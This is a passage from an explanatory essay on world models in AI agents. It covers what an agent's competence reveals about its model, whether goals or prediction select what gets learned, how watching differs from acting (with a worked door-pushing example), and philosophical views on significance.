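The improvement requires the tester to know the true probability already, or have a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions qualify. A transition passes only if the true value lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so the errors among passing transitions are low partly because of how those transitions were selected. The method is therefore better suited to auditing an agent in a simulator than to learning about an unknown environment.

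Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze with 625 positions. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed. Planning with an incomplete model of the maze, the agent consistently took near-optimal routes to the key and then the door, but it often got stuck in loops on its way to the pen and paper. An agent can therefore succeed at a long task with a poor model of most of its surroundings, as long as the model is accurate at the steps the task depends on.

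An agent's behaviour is ambiguous where it performs badly. Lu and colleagues show that someone can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. They make no claim about the transitions that fail, because the agent might have a bad model of them or might just plan badly.

### From competence to a model

These theorems let us infer a model from competence, but not goals from a model. The agents in the 2025 experiment learned their models by moving at random. If the experimenters had stopped before setting any goals, the models would have been just as accurate, though this procedure could not have revealed them.

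The tester also supplies the goals. An agent in the theorem takes a goal as input and acts on it, but needn't care whether it succeeds. An agent with a good model may still plan badly, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can then miss knowledge that researchers might find by examining the agent's internal activity.

They also suggest that goals help to produce models, because an agent that learns to do many tasks well has to learn how the world works. This could explain why some AI systems acquire abilities that nobody trained them for, and how animals came to have flexible minds. The account is plausible for some models, but their experiment doesn't test it, because no task shaped what those agents learned.

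### What decides which regularities to learn?

The best argument for goals is that there is too much to learn without some way to select what is relevant. Rafiee and Sutton, drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, point out that any two things are alike in countless ways. A door is like a wall because both have paint on them, like a lid because both have hinges, and like a window because one can leave through either. A robot that needs to get out has a reason to group the door with the window. In their view, an agent's goals and needs pick out the relevant similarities.

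The theorems lend this some support. Nayebi emphasises that an agent needs to draw only the distinctions that its tasks test in order to perform well. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise describes a model as capturing selected properties relevant to its purpose. For example, a model of the atmosphere for weather forecasting can leave out a great deal.

The same side can argue that being wrong requires a norm. If frost on a window happens to form the word "rain" and the day stays dry, the frost hasn't made a mistake. A barometer that points to "rain" on the same day is faulty, because its makers meant it to indicate the weather. Likewise, a number inside a robot can be mistaken only if something makes it a forecast. Sutton's claim that only a goal makes one response better than another is a version of this argument, as is the enactivists' appeal to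 self-maintenance.

Defenders of prediction can answer that a number is a forecast because of how a system uses it. If the robot stores "70%", compares it with what the door does and revises it after a mismatch, the number is used in a way the frost never was. The robot can then be wrong without preferring either outcome, like the robot surprised by a block with lead inside. It can also learn about the door before anyone knows how the knowledge will be used, as the agents in the 2025 experiment did.

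That is a good answer to the argument about norms, but it doesn't fully deal with selection. Prediction does select what a network represents, though it may select the wrong things. Suppose a camera has 10,000 pixels and a key covers four of them. Getting those four completely wrong, with an error of 1 each, adds 4 to the total squared error, while an error of 0.03 on each of the others adds about 9. A network with limited capacity will therefore do better to improve its picture of the walls and ignore the key, even though a robot that has to unlock the door needs detail about the key more than about the walls.

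Something has to select what an agent learns, and a goal often does this more usefully than a plain prediction error, but other things can do it too. A robot's sensors determine what it can notice, and its body determines what it can reach. Rafiee and Sutton say that the body shapes which similarities stand out, since things are graspable or climbable only for a creature that can grasp or climb. An intrinsic drive can also select, and in Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 drives, the choice of drive made a large difference to later performance. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only what an agent must learn to succeed, and it may learn much more.

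### Is watching enough?

A system trained only on video has no say in what happens. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn what tends to follow what, from models that predict how the environment responds to an action. Suppose a camera records 100 moments at the door:

| | Door opens | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pushes | 28 | 12 |
| Nobody pushes | 6 | 54 |

If the system can't tell who is pushing, it can at best predict that the door will open 34% of the time. If the recording includes the actions, the system can learn several things from the same 100 moments. People push 40% of the time, which describes their policy. The door opens after 70% of pushes and in 10% of the other moments. Somebody has pushed it in 82% of the cases where it opens, so the system can also guess actions from their results. Zhu treats all of these as parts of one joint distribution over actions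 and observations.

Even the 70% may not show what a push does. Perhaps a motor opens the door, and people push when they hear it hum. A silent video would contain the same 100 moments even if pushing had no effect. To find out, somebody has to push at moments that don't depend on the hum. If pushing does nothing, the door will then open about 34% of the time whether or not anyone pushes.

Rafiee and Sutton take a similar case from Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights may predict green, amber and red perfectly without knowing how to stop the traffic when a light breaks. They conclude that predicting a pattern and knowing how to change it differ in kind, not just in accuracy.

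Watching and acting are different, but a learner doesn't always have to act for itself. If someone else pushes a door at random and a recording shows when each push happens, a system that only watches can learn what pushing does. Text can also describe actions and their results. Zhu notes that a language model may therefore learn something about the effects of actions by learning to predict text, although training through interaction can add to this.

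V-JEPA 2, the program that moved a robot arm towards a goal picture, learned what the arm's movements did without having made any of them. Nearly all its training was ordinary video, and a small set of recordings of an arm that people had steered let it use what it had learned to plan.

Acting matters most, however, when something happens that no recording covers. If the door begins to stick in a new way, for example, no old video will show what to do about it, so somebody has to try something.

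Needing to act is still different from needing a goal:

| | No goal for the outcome | A goal for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | A program learns to predict clips of a door | A burglar watches to see when people leave |
| Acting | A robot pushes at random moments | A robot pushes to get out |

The robot that pushes at random will find out whether pushing works. The robot whose goal is to get out may push only when it hears the hum, so it could go on believing that pushing works when it doesn't. Having a goal can therefore make it harder to learn what an action does, but it also gives a robot a reason to try this door before the thousands of other things it could push.

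### When something matters

Significance depends on goals in a way that the other kinds of understanding don't. Something can matter to an agent only if some outcomes are better or worse for that agent, and a goal that someone types in doesn't guarantee that. A robot could predict what the door will do, know how a push would affect it and get through new doors on request, yet lose nothing by failing, like Barandiaran and Rama's robot that only records "failed".

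Recognising one's own mistake requires less. A robot that compares its forecast with what the door does, and then revises the forecast, has detected an error without an outside signal that it was wrong. Its makers chose accuracy as the standard, but the standard still counts as the robot's own if that only requires the comparison to take place inside the robot. It doesn't count if, as many enactivists hold, the robot's continued existence must depend on the result.

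People also have standards for perceiving that don't seem to come from a task or survival. Rafiee and Sutton describe the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that perceivers are drawn towards the best available grip on a situation. Someone leans in to see a detail or tilts her head to place a sound, usually without deciding to. She feels a slight tension when the view is poor and relief when it improves. One view is better than another for her, even if she has no use for what she sees. Gozli and Dolcini would probably say that she has a near goal, which is to get a clear view, but no distant goal.
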